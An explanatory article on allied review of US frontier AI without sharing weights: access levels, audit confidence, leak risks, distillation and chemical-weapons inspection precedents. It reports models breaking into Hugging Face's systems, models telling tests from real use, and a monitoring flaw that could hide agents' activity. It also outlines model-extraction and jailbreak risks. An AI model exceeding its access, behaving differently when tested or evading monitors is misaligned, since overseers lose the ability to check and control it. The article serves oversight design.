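# Allied oversight of US frontier AI without access to model weights

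## What allies would see and what would be withheld

Allied oversight of frontier AI without access to model weights is a proposed arrangement between the United States and friendly governments. American developers would continue to build the most advanced general-purpose AI models and keep them under American control. Officials from countries such as Britain, Japan or the Netherlands would examine how the models perform in safety tests, what the developer decides to do with them, and the developer's records. The *holder* is the government or company that keeps a model and decides what others see of it. The *reviewer* is the allied official or institute that examines what the holder shows.

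Private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop frontier AI in the United States today. A single government-led project is only a proposal, though it has some official support. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that a US commission on economic and security relations with China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024. A company, a government or some mixture of the two could therefore hold the model weights, and an ally would face much the same difficulty in each case.

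### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but anyone who copies the file can skip the research. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a competitor with a copy could reuse the model, retrain it or sell its services at negligible marginal cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage in one theft.

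The thief would still need hardware to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models run on, for its Kimi K3 model. That requirement might stop a small criminal group, but it would not stop a state with its own data centres.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been copied. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models whose developers publish the weights on purpose: a hosting site can take the file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, alter it and pass it on. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a faulty safeguard for every user at once, or cut a user off. It can do none of this with a copy someone else holds, and a thief can strip the safeguards out. Letting the weights out is therefore an irreversible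 mistake in designing allied oversight, whereas a holder that shows its allies too little can show them more the next month.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A RAND Corporation study cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* found that keeping out determined states may be impossible without government help. Insiders are also a risk because building a large model takes many teams, so many people already have access to the weights, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Giving foreign reviewers the same access would increase that number.

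*Algorithmic secrets* are undisclosed knowledge of how a model is designed and trained, such as the recipe for its training data or a method that makes training cheaper. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such knowledge could let others train powerful models with fewer resources or unlock new capabilities, and companies increasingly leave it unpublished for commercial reasons. It can help a thief build several future models, whereas stolen weights provide only one. It is also harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can remember it and a few lines of a training record can contain it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says developers probably neglect the security of algorithmic secrets more than that of weights, and *AI Integrity* (2026) calls the whole field "significantly underdeveloped". Withholding the weights from a reviewer is therefore not enough to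 protect these secrets, since a detailed test report or an unedited log could reveal a training method.

A model's ordinary answers have some value to anyone trying to copy it. In *distillation*, which requires no break-in, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies issued an advisory on the practice in September 2026. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from exchanges with American models since 2024. The risk of distillation gives the holder a reason to limit how many questions even a friendly tester may ask a model, and that risk varies with the level of access.

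### What each side wants

The holder fears theft by adversaries, leaks through partners, and losing its lead, possibly to firms in allied countries. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for countries outside the two AI superpowers, notes in *a roadmap for ai middle powers* that some American policy writers doubt the US should share even within the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Washington hesitates to share with these allies, it will hesitate more with a wider group.

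The allies start from a weaker position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so "cannot regulate at the point of model creation". It can still set conditions on how companies deploy models in its own market. That helps with a chatbot sold in Tokyo, but does little about a model that an attacker abroad uses against a Japanese power grid, or one that the American government uses but that never goes on sale.

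Governments in this position fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while bearing the brunt of its harms (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that a dependent country could keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control of the systems it relies on. Both works point to a June 2026 US directive that temporarily cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Afterwards, Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, asked that trusted partners have a place in the process, so that controls would not be "something that gets imposed" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

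Washington might make concessions because the American AI industry depends on lithography machines, memory chips and materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. Winter-Levy and co-authors regard such chokepoints as leverage worth having in almost any future. Brookings advises against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that a sensible strategy avoids. Another possible reason is legitimacy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a joint project of the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one led by a single state or by large technology companies. The supply-chain argument probably counts for more at present, because Axios describes a White House that judges partners by how they help the United States win the AI race.

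### Evaluations, deployment decisions and audit logs

The compromise is to let the reviewer examine what the holder learns, decides and records about a model, while withholding the model itself. This arrangement usually takes one or more of three forms.

Allies may review *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers may check whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether a determined user can get around its safeguards. The reviewer might read the holder's results or run its own tests on a model that stays on the holder's servers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests American models, although its work was interrupted in 2026.

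Allies may also review *deployment decisions*, meaning decisions to release a model, widen its use, or put it to work inside the project or the government. The definition includes internal use because a model can do consequential work, such as helping to build its successor, long before any customer sees it. Reviewers need to read the holder's reasoning well before a release if their objections are to affect the decision.

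The remaining form is review of *audit logs*, which are records the holder keeps, for someone else to check, of what it trained, ran, changed or decided. Entries might show when a training run began and how much computing power it used, when one version of a model replaced another, and who approved the change. A reviewer can use them to compare what the holder announced with what it did. Algorithmic secrets are most likely to appear in these logs, so the holder will want to blank out or summarise parts of them.

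Suppose tests show that a new model can break into well-defended company networks, and the holder decides to offer it to only 200 vetted organisations. Allies would learn about the danger from the evaluation and about the holder's plan to contain it from the deployment decision. Six months later, they could check the log to see whether the number was still 200. An ally that received only the evaluation would know that the model was dangerous but not who was using it.

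This kind of oversight, which means checking the holder's conduct and having some influence on it, differs from using the model and from sharing in its profits. Political argument often confuses the three. Anthropic offered use when it extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries in 2026. A ministry that searches its own software for flaws with Mythos learns very little about what Anthropic has built since or plans to release. Conversely, a reviewer could inspect test results for years without any right to use the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that proposes a US-led project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, separates the three. Under its proposal, companies could buy a share of the profits but get no vote, and countries outside the project could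 buy access to some models.

Published proposals cover parts of such an arrangement. Forethought's plan would give allied governments a vote on deployment and other major decisions, but it would also give them encrypted pieces of the weights, so the United States would not have sole possession of the model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. Verification is central to their agreement because the parties do not trust each other, which makes it a harder case than oversight among allies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that constraints on the development and deployment of frontier models can be open to verification and independent audit. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026),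 however, lists verification among the technical problems to solve before countries can show each other that their AI systems comply with agreed properties. No government has adopted a complete design that combines allied review of evaluations, deployment decisions and logs with rules on what the holder of the weights may withhold.

### Four questions for judging an arrangement

Allies can remain uninformed or powerless even under an arrangement whose terms seem generous. Four questions help identify such an arrangement, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

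1. *Does the reviewer see the relevant facts?* What is relevant depends on what the ally fears. A government worried about attacks on its hospitals gains little from a model's chemistry scores. The tests themselves may also fall short: according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), evaluators still have trouble knowing what to test for, building the tests and drawing out a model's full capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before deployment. In that case the holder may have shown the reviewer everything it has, and the relevant fact is still missing.

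2. *Can the reviewer tell that the facts are genuine?* A holder could test one version of a model and deploy another, or leave an awkward result out of the file. This need not be fraud, since developers update models often and a report can simply go out of date. One check, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes, is to repeat the tests on the model that customers use and see whether it performs much as before. That check is no help with a model that the holder uses only internally. Running the tests inside secure hardware could in principle tie a result to a particular model, though existing chips may not be secure enough for use between states.

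3. *Can the reviewer choose where to look and report home?* If the holder picks every test and every page of the log, the reviewer learns what the holder is content for it to learn. Choice matters most when something unexpected turns up and the reviewer wants to follow it. Reporting is a separate matter. An official who finds a serious danger but has signed an undertaking not to describe it to ministers has informed nobody who can act. The holder has a fair concern here too, because every further reader in an allied capital is another possible leak. An arrangement therefore has to specify who at home may hear what, and how soon.

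4. *Can the findings change a decision?* The decision may be the holder's: to delay a release, to add a safeguard, to keep a model away from some users. An ally's influence over it could run from a right to comment, through a right to demand a delay, up to a veto. But the decision may also be the ally's own. A government that learns in March of a model due out in June can use the interval to repair its networks or to restrict the model in its own market, even if the holder ignores every objection it raises. Advance warning of this sort asks much less of Washington than a veto does. It is no protection against a harm that the ally cannot prepare for at home.

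## Levels of access and what each could leak

Access for testing a model ranges from typing questions into a chat window to reading the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. Evaluators usually divide this range into *black-box*, *grey-box* and *white-box* access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap by listing the data that belongs at each level and what could leak from it.

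### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include access to the model's raw reasoning, the text it writes before its answer, which companies often hide from customers. Under their definition, the evaluator may also switch off the filters that block dangerous questions, or query a *helpful-only* version that the developer never trained to refuse. These options help the evaluator distinguish a model that cannot explain how to make a nerve agent from one that can but refuses.

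Grey-box access adds some information about how the model produces an output. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator who sees those probabilities can estimate how likely a short answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Grey-box evaluators may also *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further on their own data) to see what a determined user could get it to do. They may see some *activations*, the numbers the model computes between question and answer.

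White-box access gives the evaluator all the activations and the *gradients*, which show how the output would shift if an internal number changed slightly. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal state as it runs and fine-tune the model towards any objective. The developer doesn't have to hand over the weights for any of this. As Charnock and colleagues point out, evaluators can use such tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises.

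The data can still reveal a lot about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which Nicholas Carlini and others worked out a model's *hidden dimension* from its token probabilities. The hidden dimension is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and is a guide to the model's size. To choose the next token, the model multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them. If the list has 8,000 entries, every set of scores the model can produce lies in a space of at most 8,000 dimensions. Anyone who collects somewhat more than 8,000 sets can calculate the dimension of that space, and so the length of the list. White-box data reveals even more, and could in principle help an attacker recover some of the weights.

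Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of model access with documents and time into three *Access Levels*. Level 1 pairs black-box access with basic facts, such as which topics the developer excluded from the training data. Level 2 pairs grey-box access with a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. Level 3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and how it was selected, and full internal test reports. This puts training records at the same level as the most revealing technical access, although a holder could grant either without the other.

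All three levels assume evaluators get at least 20 working days, but in 2025 Britain's AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. They thought developers could clearly provide Level 2 access.

How much extra access helps depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access, number of queries and size. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to some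 other input. For spotting lies by four language models, most of the benefit came with the first internal layer the auditor could see.

The swapped-response test addresses something close to an ally's worry that a holder might pass off one result as another. But it used 1,500 small classifiers built for the experiment, so it gives little evidence of how much access the same check would need on a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a company unwilling to open up its model might offer more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades, because some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find from outside, however much documentation the evaluator has.

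### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines what a developer could lose by giving third parties access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the framework in May 2026 with support from Google. The framework draws on three online workshops held in late 2025 and on 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier AI companies.

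The framework adopts the three Access Levels but sorts access by the kind of thing an evaluator touches. There are seven types: the model's outputs, its internals to read, its internals to change, its configuration, its training and evaluation data, the tools connected to it, and the computers it runs on. The authors then ask how far each type contributes to seven risks:

- *model theft*, in which someone obtains a working copy;
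- *capability reconstruction*, in which someone learns enough about the process to build a similar model;
- *model manipulation*, such as planting a backdoor;
- *jailbreaks*, which get round the model's safeguards;
- *accidental exposure* of sensitive material;
- *credential compromise*, in which someone steals an evaluator's login;
- *access persistence*, in which a login keeps working after the evaluation ends.

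A high rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives the ratings for the four risks most relevant to allied review. It has eight rows because Hurel and colleagues rate training data and evaluation results separately.

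| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Configuration | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
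| Connected tools | Not rated | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are workshop participants' judgements, not measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, but they are still useful for planning allied review. Evaluation results, which allies would probably read most often, cannot leak the model itself but are rated high for accidental exposure. A file of results shows which attacks worked on the model, which helps even an attacker without access to the weights. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change internals the riskiest type of access. This includes fine-tuning, so an allied institute that wants to fine-tune should expect to work on an isolated copy.

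Accidental exposure has already happened with outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Under the kind of arrangement considered here, the developer would not share the weights.

Hurel and colleagues set out technical, procedural and contractual controls for every risk on their list except model manipulation. To guard against theft, they suggest secure hardware that keeps the weights from leaving, recorded sessions, security screening of staff, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To guard against capability reconstruction, they suggest giving each evaluator only what the task requires and reviewing the pattern of its queries. They also suggest that logins expire automatically. Developers would run most of the technical controls, and nearly everything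 else would be a joint responsibility.

The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly leaves out government regulators. Some of its controls would be much weaker against a foreign state. A US company can sue an evaluation firm that breaks a confidentiality agreement, but would have little hope of suing the Japanese government. Under the framework, evaluators would also have to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a fixed number of hours. But an allied official's first duty is to report to ministers at home, and an ally's intelligence service might prefer to keep a new jailbreak for its own use.

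To protect secrets, a government can vet its officials, prosecute them for leaks and store papers on classified networks, which a small non-profit cannot. But it is also a more obvious target for foreign spies. The holder of a secret may also not be free to share it with whomever it trusts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that export controls may limit what foreign nationals are allowed to see.

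### How much confidence an audit supports

Two reviewers with the same access could reach conclusions that deserve very different amounts of trust. One might spend three weeks on a single product, while the other spends a year comparing the company's records with what its staff say. Brundage and colleagues use four *AI Assurance Levels* to grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit of a whole company.

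At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through its ordinary interface and take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal. The next level takes months and uses grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use, so they can catch sloppy work and hand-picked results, but they would probably miss an undisclosed training run. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the second.

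The third level is a multi-year engagement with white-box access to every model and authority to examine any decision, which should expose most concealment. The fourth is designed for a company that is actively trying to cheat. It includes unannounced inspections, tests for tampered hardware and the ability to inspect the weights, and the authors call its results "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. They recommended the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

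Allies who agree to leave the weights and training methods in American hands would therefore get roughly the second level. They might add parts of the third, such as continuous monitoring, but not its unrestricted access to models and training data. The second level assumes that the company is not deliberately deceiving its auditors. Allies may accept that assumption when checking whether a company followed its own release procedure, but it is harder to accept when they want to know whether the company has a more capable, undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds a flagship product to be well controlled but misses a riskier system used only inside the company.

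### A terabyte of weights and a ten-page note

The enormous size of a weights file helps a holder that wants to let reviewers in, because a cap on outbound data can make the file slow to copy out. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte, and would take 1,000 days to leave a data centre whose only outbound channel carries at most 1 gigabyte a day. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of rules for defending AI models against the most capable attackers, recommends such a cap, enforced by hardware and set according to the size of the model.

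The cap works even if the holder never notices the break-in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, an attacker cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes by any method from a data centre that lets only 10 gigabytes out. Compression would shorten the time needed to steal the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each, then retrain the model to recover lost performance. The file in the example would then be 125 gigabytes and could be taken out in 125 days. A careful holder would set a lower cap, which is feasible because text also compresses very well, usually better than weights.

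A reviewer who only reads text would hardly notice a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, which is enough for about 250 million tokens at four bytes each. White-box data takes up far more space. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, each token produces a million numbers, or 2 megabytes at two bytes each. The daily limit would cover the activations for just 500 tokens, about a page of text. A reviewer who needs activations would therefore have to run the analysis inside the protected area and take out only the results. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends the same solution for any system that needs large amounts of data.

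None of this protects a training method. A ten-page note describing one might take up 30 kilobytes, which a channel that carries 1 gigabyte a day would pass in about three seconds. A reviewer who understood the method could also carry it out in their head. *AI Security Priorities* describes the conviction of a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages of trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and software for training advanced AI. A limit designed to stop a terabyte would have let all of that material through.

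The holder can therefore protect weights mainly with machines that restrict how much data leaves, but to protect methods it has to control which people see what. *AI Security Priorities* describes checking people in sensitive AI roles either by extending the national security clearance system to them or by carrying out narrower background checks, for instance for links to foreign intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats weights and research ideas as the core secrets of AI, calls information security a social challenge as well as a technical one.

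A holder can also divide the knowledge. *AI Integrity* suggests separating the teams that filter training data so that no insider understands the whole process, though it concedes that this has downsides. In an allied review, one official might see the computing records and another the safety tests. Each would have less to leak, but both might miss that a large training run in March had no matching safety tests. RUSI also rates the risks to the two secrets separately. It rates reading a model's internals high for theft and medium for reconstruction, while it rates training data high for reconstruction and does not count it as a route to theft.

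### Imitating a model through its answers

Distillation gets around both kinds of protection because the imitator needs only a large number of the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September 2026 advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI adds that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

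A cap on outgoing data does little here. A billion tokens of text is about 4 gigabytes, which the channel in the earlier example could carry in four days. The holder has to limit or monitor the questions instead, and that can interfere with honest testing. The agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, but a testing institute with one week to test a new model also behaves this way. They also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected imitators. If a holder's system misidentified an allied tester as an imitator, the tester would unknowingly measure degraded answers. A testing agreement should exempt the reviewer's accounts from such measures, and the reviewer would want a way to check that the exemption works.

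The greater danger is that somebody steals an allied government's login or stored transcripts, since the government itself probably would not distil an American model. Transcripts with raw reasoning would be especially valuable to a thief, because the agencies list extracting reasoning among the imitators' advanced tactics. Hurel and colleagues would forbid evaluators from collecting outputs in a form suited to distillation, and would require them to store securely any transcripts they keep.

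### A ladder for allied officials

An agreement between governments would do better to list the data it covers than to rely on the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. Specialists use these terms differently, so two governments could agree to "grey-box access" and expect different things. Charnock and colleagues place raw reasoning at the black-box level, while Hurel and colleagues place it at the grey-box level. Brundage and colleagues include the model's token scores in their lowest level of audit. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box access to mean having the logs and prompts of a deployed system, with no view of the model's internals.

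The ladder below is an illustration that combines these schemes. No government has adopted it.

| Rung | What allied officials see | Who sees it | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published summaries | Headline test results and stated safeguards | Anyone | Hints about what the model can do |
| 2. Confidential reports | Full test results and the reasoning behind a release | Named officials in each allied capital | Weak points in the safeguards |
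| 3. Questions to the model | Outputs and raw reasoning, with filters on or off | Vetted testers at a national institute | Imitation through outputs; new jailbreaks |
| 4. Adjustments to the model | Token probabilities; results of fine-tuning an isolated copy | A few of those testers | The model's size and design; ways to strip out safeguards |
| 5. Analysis of internals | Results of tools run on activations inside the holder's data centre | Two or three specialists | Design details and, in principle, some of the weights |
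| 6. Supervised on-site work | Selected logs, internal systems and conversations with staff | Individuals the holder has approved by name | Training methods carried away in memory |

A reviewer can skip levels. A government worried about attacks on its hospitals may need only the third level, where its own testers can try the model against the software its hospitals use. To find out how a developer uses a model internally, a government would need the sixth level, but might never have to query the model. Cost limits how many governments can reach the higher levels. A small country could read reports at the second level and rely on a larger ally's institute for the testing.

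A private evaluator's visit to Anthropic in 2026 shows what the sixth rung can involve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at the company trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. The flaws METR found included a single setting that could cause the monitoring system to misclassify the agents' activity, so that much of it would probably escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

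METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI after some of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation kept to seven questions agreed in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Being on site therefore does not guarantee much access. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host evaluators and give them access like that of employees.

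On-site work can protect weights better than remote testing, because the holder does not have to send logins or sensitive data over the internet. But it puts training methods at greater risk, because a visitor may overhear a conversation or see a screen unrelated to the assessment, and staff may say more over lunch than they would in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest escorts, company-owned laptops, separate workspaces and a check of all notes before they leave the building. They also propose a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. For allied officials, the waiting period would have to cover AI companies in their own country, including any that their government funds.

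The holder could reasonably ask to approve individual visitors, as states already do with international nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But if it rejected every specialist who could understand the logs, the ally would formally have access to the sixth rung but be unable to use it.

An existing American legal instrument might be adapted to these levels of access. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, proposes extending cooperative research and development agreements to Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact. The US Department of Energy uses these agreements to let companies work with its laboratories under set rules on security and intellectual property. They are also the model for industry's part in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that links the department's supercomputers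 for AI research. All 24 organisations that had joined by December 2025 were American, and the order creating the programme mentioned collaboration with allies in only one vague sentence.

Sofi would give allies tiered access. The United States would approve work on agreed defence priorities in advance, consider exploratory projects case by case, and notify Congress when an ally's use of the machines passed a set threshold. Each agreement would forbid transfers to other countries, allow termination, and let the United States monitor how the ally used what it received.

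The proposal is about using supercomputers, so it would not give an ally any right to inspect a model or question its release. The tiers could still be used for oversight. Washington might approve the second and third rungs in advance for a list of allied institutes, and decide each request for the fifth or sixth separately. A private developer would also have to agree, since an arrangement with the Department of Energy's laboratories would not by itself give access to OpenAI's records. Vetting would also be slow, because the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances and an official already cleared in Canberra would have to be vetted again.

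## Managed access in chemical weapons inspections

Governments already let foreign inspectors into military bases and chemical plants that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection. Some of the most detailed rules for such visits come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons. It had 193 member states in December 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

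Most chemical weapons inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared. A member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a *challenge inspection*, which takes place at short notice and can cover any site in the other state, declared or not. Under *managed access*, the inspected state may hide sensitive items during the visit but must still help the inspectors resolve the suspicion that prompted it. An AI developer that wanted to answer an ally's suspicions without revealing its training methods would need a similar arrangement.

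### From the request to the final report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives states the right to request an inspection. States should, where possible, first put their questions to each other, and a state that receives a question has 10 days to answer. But the state that asked can request an inspection without waiting for the answer.

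The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council of 41 member states. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of the 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

A separate annex, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out what the request must contain and how quickly everyone must act. The requesting state must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the site and the suspected violation, and give the information behind its suspicion. The main time limits are as follows.

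| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Director-General notifies the state to be inspected | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry |
| The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after the team's arrival |
| The host brings the team to the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival |
| The two sides finish negotiating the perimeter | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
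| The host lets the team inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless the host agrees to extend it |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after it returns to its base |
| The host receives a draft of the final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The *perimeter* is the line around the area inspectors want to examine, and it must run at least 10 metres outside any building. A host that objects to the requested line can propose a different one, but the alternative must enclose the whole original area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours, the host's line becomes final. The host must still provide access within the area first requested, so it mainly gains time by objecting. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, a host that uses every hour available can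 keep inspectors outside for 120 hours, or five days, after it learns of the request. The limits are tighter for sites the host has already declared, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arrival.

Exit monitoring under the treaty is meant to stop the host from emptying the site during those days. The host must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, and the inspectors take over the monitoring once they reach the perimeter. They may inspect departing vehicles, again under managed access, but may not search people leaving the site or their private cars.

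No citizen of the requesting state or the host state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state can ask to send an observer, who may stay in touch with an embassy. The host can turn the observer away, but the final report must mention the refusal. The report must also assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. The host may ask the OPCW to leave out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW decides. Every member state then receives the report. The Council considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council can consider charging the requesting state some of the cost.

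### What the host may hide

The host must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitution permits, for instance its rules on property and searches. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention then gives examples of what the host may do to protect items that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
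- log off computers and turn off devices that show data;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- have the inspectors pick a set number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the concern in another way and to show that anything it has covered or closed has no connection with the suspected violation. Under the treaty, it can do the latter by, for example, lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If inspectors want to enter a hall that contains a secret missile, the host could put a sheet over the missile and let them see that the hall has no tanks, pipes or ventilation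 for handling toxic chemicals.

The weak point is the word "reasonable". The treaty forbids a host to use national security as a cover for a violation, but inspectors who face a locked door cannot tell why the host locked it and have no power to open it. They can only report that the host refused access and offered nothing useful in exchange, and leave the other member states to draw their own conclusions.

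Trial inspections suggest that managed access protects secrets quite well. By 2002, eight countries, including Britain, India and the United States, had run trials (Tucker, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2002). British officials ran theirs at government sites and concluded that they could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they prepared the site carefully. They also learned not to be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt led around by their hosts. They advised inspectors to follow paper trails, look for anomalies and seek corroborating evidence for whatever the host told them.

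It is less clear how well managed access catches cheats, because a government that stages a trial at its own site usually has no illegal weapons there to hide. Tucker adds that the trials used teams of about ten, whereas a large military or industrial site could need many more inspectors. A workshop whose proceedings he edited imagined a challenge inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex. In the scenario, the OPCW needed 30 inspectors, but each airline flying to the country had only ten free seats per flight. The OPCW also had no separate budget for the mission and had to cut routine inspections to pay for it. Tucker thought that even with good access, inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies that pointed strongly to a violation.

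### What happens to the inspectors' notes

A host has to worry about what inspectors take home as well as what they see. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets the rules for handling this information. The OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and its inspectors may not record anything they come across by accident that is unrelated to the treaty. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The OPCW must notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that country. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one site can stay locked up there.

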